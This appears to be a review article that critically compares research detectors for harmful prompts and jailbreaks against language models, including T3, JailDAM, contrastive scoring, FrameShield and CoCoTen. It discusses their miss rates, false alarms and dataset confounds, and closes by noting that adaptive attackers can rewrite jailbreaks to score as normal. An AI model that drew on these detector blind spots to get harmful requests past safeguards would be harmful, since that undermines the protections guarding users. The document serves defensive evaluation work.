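| Harmful prompts from | AUROC, T3 mixture | AUROC, T3 SVM | AUROC, PolyGuard | Missed, T3 mixture | Missed, T3 SVM | Missed, PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.968 | 0.958 | 0.867 | 15.8% | 17.3% | 66.5% |
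| JailbreakBench | 0.759 | 0.862 | 0.790 | 53.6% | 45.4% | 72.0% |
| HarmBench | 0.758 | 0.810 | 0.860 | 67.0% | 58.5% | 64.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.828 | 0.759 | 0.850 | 59.0% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| BeaverTails | 0.728 | 0.608 | 0.807 | 78.5% | 87.6% | 72.7% |
| XSTest | 0.679 | 0.580 | 0.801 | 81.4% | 87.6% | 87.1% |

T3 does well on AdvBench but misses at least 45% of the harmful prompts in every other collection. PolyGuard has a higher AUROC than both versions of T3 on four of the six collections. Llama Guard, another safety classifier, missed 36.0% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, fewer than either version of T3, when Ganguly and colleagues used its probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers.

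The same detector was much better at detecting toxic language. Across six collections of hateful or toxic text, the SVM version's AUROC ranged from 0.963 to 0.994, and it missed between 2.0% and 18.6% of the text. Insults and slurs probably stand out from ordinary instructions more than politely worded harmful requests do.

### A score that depends on the other prompts

Coverage and recall depend on the other prompts in the batch that the detector is scoring. Suppose embeddings have one dimension, *k* is 1, and the safe reference prompts lie at 0, 1, 2, ..., 10. An attack lies at 12. If the batch contains a similar attack at 12.1, the ball around the first attack has a radius of 0.1 and contains no safe prompt, so the attack looks unusual. If its nearest neighbour in the batch is an ordinary prompt at 9.5, the ball has a radius of 2.5 and reaches the safe prompt at 10, so by this measure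 the same attack looks normal.

Recall and coverage provide much of T3's accuracy. In four tests, T3 missed at most 4% of harmful texts when it used only these two measures, compared with 21% to 35% when it used only precision and density. If the test batches contained many similar harmful prompts, the results may overstate how well T3 would detect a single attack among ordinary requests.

### Did T3 recognise harm or an unfamiliar source?

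In most of T3's tests, the safe prompts come from instruction collections and the harmful prompts from other datasets, so a detector could do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. General-purpose embeddings are very good at this, as Uppaal and colleagues found with RoBERTa.

When fitted to general prompts, T3 had an AUROC of at least 0.995 on harmful prompts about coding and human resources, but those figures don't show whether it would also flag harmless prompts about code or hiring. The SVM version's AUROC was between 0.977 and 0.982 in 14 languages, and Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content has a signature that doesn't depend on language. But the safe prompts came from OpenAssistant and the harmful ones from a different collection, so the detector may have been responding to differences between the collections. Adding harmless prompts in each language from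 a third source would test this.

One experiment shows T3 and other OOD methods responding to novelty alone. When the reference set contained only maths problems, nearly all the methods separated maths from philosophy, literature and cooking. This is useful for keeping a maths tutor on topic, but off-topic text, such as a recipe, isn't necessarily malicious.

OR-Bench gives better evidence that T3 can respond to harm, because the safe and toxic prompts come from the same benchmark and the safe ones were chosen to look risky. The two versions of T3 had AUROCs of 0.911 and 0.934 and missed 22.2% and 25.2% of the toxic prompts, while Llama Guard missed 14.8%. However, Ganguly and colleagues refitted T3 for this test on 3,500 of OR-Bench's safe prompts, so the safe test prompts resembled the data it was fitted on.

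The paper presents this test as a measure of over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. If the rates are for missed harmful prompts, as seems likely from the numbers, the threshold lets through 95% of safe prompts for every method that returns a continuous score. In that case, the comparison measures how often each method misses harmful prompts rather than over-refusal.

T3 and every other method that Ganguly and colleagues tried did no better than chance (AUROC about 0.5) on a harder pairing, with preferred chatbot replies as normal data and rejected replies as OOD. The two often differ by only a few words, and some preferred replies contain profanity. The team attributes the failure to the normal data, but this explanation also implies a limit of the method, since a detector can't learn what is acceptable from examples that include what it should reject.

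The T3 paper also tests the method on HILL, an attack that makes harmful requests look innocent, and reports an AUROC of 0.98 with an error rate of 4.4%. This is encouraging, but HILL's prompts follow a common style. Testing T3 on harmless questions in that style would show whether it detects the hidden purpose or only the style.

### When harmless inputs are new

The vision-language paper reports a test of this kind on JailDAM, a 2025 detector that learns only from harmless inputs. JailDAM uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress normal inputs and rebuild them, and it flags an input as unusual when the rebuilding error is large.

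The table shows what happened when the test included harmless inputs from sources JailDAM had not seen, such as questions about medical images.

| Test | AUROC | Precision | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harmless inputs | 0.913 | 94.9% | 97.6% |
| With unseen harmless inputs | 0.706 | 56.9% | 94.5% |

JailDAM still caught most attacks, but 43% of the inputs it flagged were harmless. The number of harmless inputs in the second test could explain some of the drop in precision, but not the drop in AUROC. The detector was largely flagging inputs because they were unfamiliar, whether or not they were malicious.

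A simple Mahalanobis detector had scored even higher than JailDAM on the original test, with an AUROC of 0.994. It was fitted to activations from the middle of the vision-language model LLaVA on 414 harmless examples. All the harmless inputs in that test came from one dataset, so the near-perfect score is weak evidence of how well the detector would handle the range of things users might send.

### Comparing distances to harmless and malicious examples

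The paper's remedy, representational contrastive scoring, measures two distances:

score = distance to the nearest harmless group − distance to the nearest malicious group

A high score marks an input as malicious. Three invented inputs show the difference from a detector that uses only the first distance.

| Input | Distance to harmless examples | Distance to malicious examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
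| Harmless question on a new topic | 8 | 12 | −4 |
| Jailbreak similar to known ones | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| New kind of jailbreak | 9 | 11 | −2 |

A detector that flags any input at a distance of more than 5 from the harmless examples would flag all three inputs: the harmless question, the familiar jailbreak and the new kind of jailbreak. The contrastive score, with a threshold of 0, accepts the harmless question and flags the familiar jailbreak, but it also accepts the new kind. The score is in effect a likelihood ratio that uses a model of malicious inputs instead of a general language model.

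The method takes the last token's activation from a middle layer. It uses the layer that best separates pairs of almost identical prompts, one harmless and one harmful. A small network then reduces the activation from about 4,000 numbers to 256, keeping examples from the same dataset together and moving the harmless and malicious averages apart. One version scores a prompt by its Mahalanobis distance to each dataset, and the other by its distances to the 50th nearest harmless example and the 50th nearest malicious one.

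The training data had about 2,000 examples. The test set had equal numbers of harmless and malicious inputs, some text-only and some image-based. For one large attack collection, the training attacks came from two families and the test attacks came from a third. The table shows the results for LLaVA, and the figures for the two new scores are averages over 20 runs.

| Detector | Learns from | AUROC | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
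|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | harmless only | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| JailDAM with contrast | both kinds | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| Contrastive neighbours | both kinds | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| Contrastive Mahalanobis | both kinds | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |

Malicious examples clearly help, but at the chosen thresholds, adding them to JailDAM mostly increased the number of attacks it caught and barely reduced false alarms. False alarms fell most with the new scores, which also use LLaVA's own activations. These scores were less precise on another model, Qwen2.5-VL. At one of the best layers, the neighbour version flagged 18.7% of harmless inputs and the Mahalanobis version 24.2%. The results pool all the harmless inputs, so they don't show how often the new scores flag those from unseen sources.

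Multi-turn attacks are a real counterpart to the third row of the invented example. Each request looks nearly harmless, and the malicious purpose emerges gradually. Both contrastive scores failed to detect these attacks without examples of them in training, but detection improved dramatically with 5 to 10 examples. The method adapts quickly to a new attack, but only after someone has found examples of it.

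### Separating a request from its framing

Farzam and colleagues divide a prompt into a goal (what the user wants) and a framing (how the user presents it), and look for malice in the framing. To jailbreak a model, attackers often keep a harmful goal and change the framing until the model complies.

GoalFrameBench is a set of 6,269 harmful and harmless prompts designed to separate a prompt's goal from its framing. GPT-4.1 wrote some prompts with the same goal and different framings, and others with the same framing and different goals. A small network called ReDAct then learns to turn a chat model's activations into a goal vector and a framing vector. Its training makes goal vectors similar for prompts that share a goal, and framing vectors similar for prompts that share a framing.

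The separation between framing and goal is only partial. In Llama-3-8B, framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing vector, and the goal explained 18%. Farzam and colleagues don't aim for complete separation, because some framings suit only some goals.

The FrameShield detector starts with the framing vectors of about 1,200 harmless prompts and discards the directions that account for 80% of their variation. It scores a new prompt by how far the prompt departs from normal in the remaining directions, and flags it if the score is above the 95th percentile of harmless scores. Podolskiy and colleagues found that OOD user requests also stand out in low-variance directions like these.

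The version of FrameShield that uses the last layer had an accuracy of 0.58 to 0.82 on GoalFrameBench across eight chat models. It was more accurate on seven of the eight than JBShield, an earlier detector that also uses a model's activations. A second version uses harmful examples to choose the best layer, and its accuracy ranged from 0.74 to 0.94.

The main results don't include AUROC or false alarm rates, but false alarm rates can be estimated from accuracy and F1 if we assume that half the test prompts are jailbreaks. On Llama-3-8B, an accuracy of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.79 would mean that the last-layer version catches about 68% of jailbreaks and flags about 4% of harmless prompts. On Llama-2-7B, an accuracy of 0.58 and an F1 of 0.70 would mean that it catches nearly all jailbreaks but flags about four-fifths of harmless prompts, far more than the 5% the threshold was meant to flag.

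FrameShield also detects only attacks that rely on how a request is framed. A harmful request in plain words has an ordinary framing, so the chat model itself would have to refuse it. The detector may also flag harmless requests with elaborate settings, such as one from a novelist. Harmless prompts with unusual framings from outside GoalFrameBench would be a good test of this.

### Classifiers trained on known jailbreaks

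CoCoTen doesn't need a chat model. It counts how often words occur near each other in each prompt, compresses the counts into a few numbers per prompt, and labels a new prompt according to its nearest labelled neighbours. With 20% of the prompts labelled, its F1 ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 on four collections. With only 0.5% labelled, its F1 ranged from 0.65 to 0.83, while a random forest, a standard classifier, scored 0.33 to 0.42.

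Two of the four collections contain jailbreaks from the same repository but use different harmless prompts. When the harmless prompts also came from that repository, CoCoTen's F1 was 0.69 and BERT's was 0.65. When they came from another collection, the scores rose to 0.89 and 0.94. Kadali and Papalexakis attribute the weaker results to problems with the datasets, such as repeated prompts. The scores may also differ because prompts from two sources are easier to separate than jailbreaks and harmless prompts from one source. If so, even a classifier trained on labelled attacks can flag harmless prompts because they come from an unfamiliar source.

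The classifier in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* uses activations from each layer of eight language models. Jailbreaks were easy to separate from harmless prompts even in the early layers, whereas word-substitution attacks on BERT were almost undetectable until layer 10. Many of the study's jailbreaks are explicit instructions about how the model should behave, so their wording may be enough to distinguish them from ordinary requests.

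Kadali and Papalexakis then used the classifier to change how a model runs. The system skipped a layer when the classifier estimated, from that layer's activations, that the probability of a jailbreak was above 0.7. They tested this on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed. Skipping layers stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted the answers to 6 of 100 harmless prompts. They counted incoherent or cut-off answers to jailbreaks as successes, which makes sense if the only aim is to prevent harm.

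The test jailbreaks came from a collection that also supplied jailbreaks for the training set, so this is not a test on new kinds of attack. The study also left out attacks that a program generates by optimisation.

### Attackers who know about the detector

The main experiments in all five papers use existing attacks, or prompts that GPT-4.1 rewrote without feedback from the detector. They don't measure what happens when an attacker tries to get past both the detector and the chat model. The vision-language paper acknowledges that attackers could study its method and adapt. In general, an attacker who can observe or imitate an embedding-based detector can search for harmful prompts that it scores as normal.

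Such an attacker has more freedom than Yoo and colleagues' adaptive attacker, who had to keep each altered review close to the original. A jailbreak doesn't have to resemble any particular text, so the attacker can rewrite it completely as long as the chat model still gives the forbidden answer.
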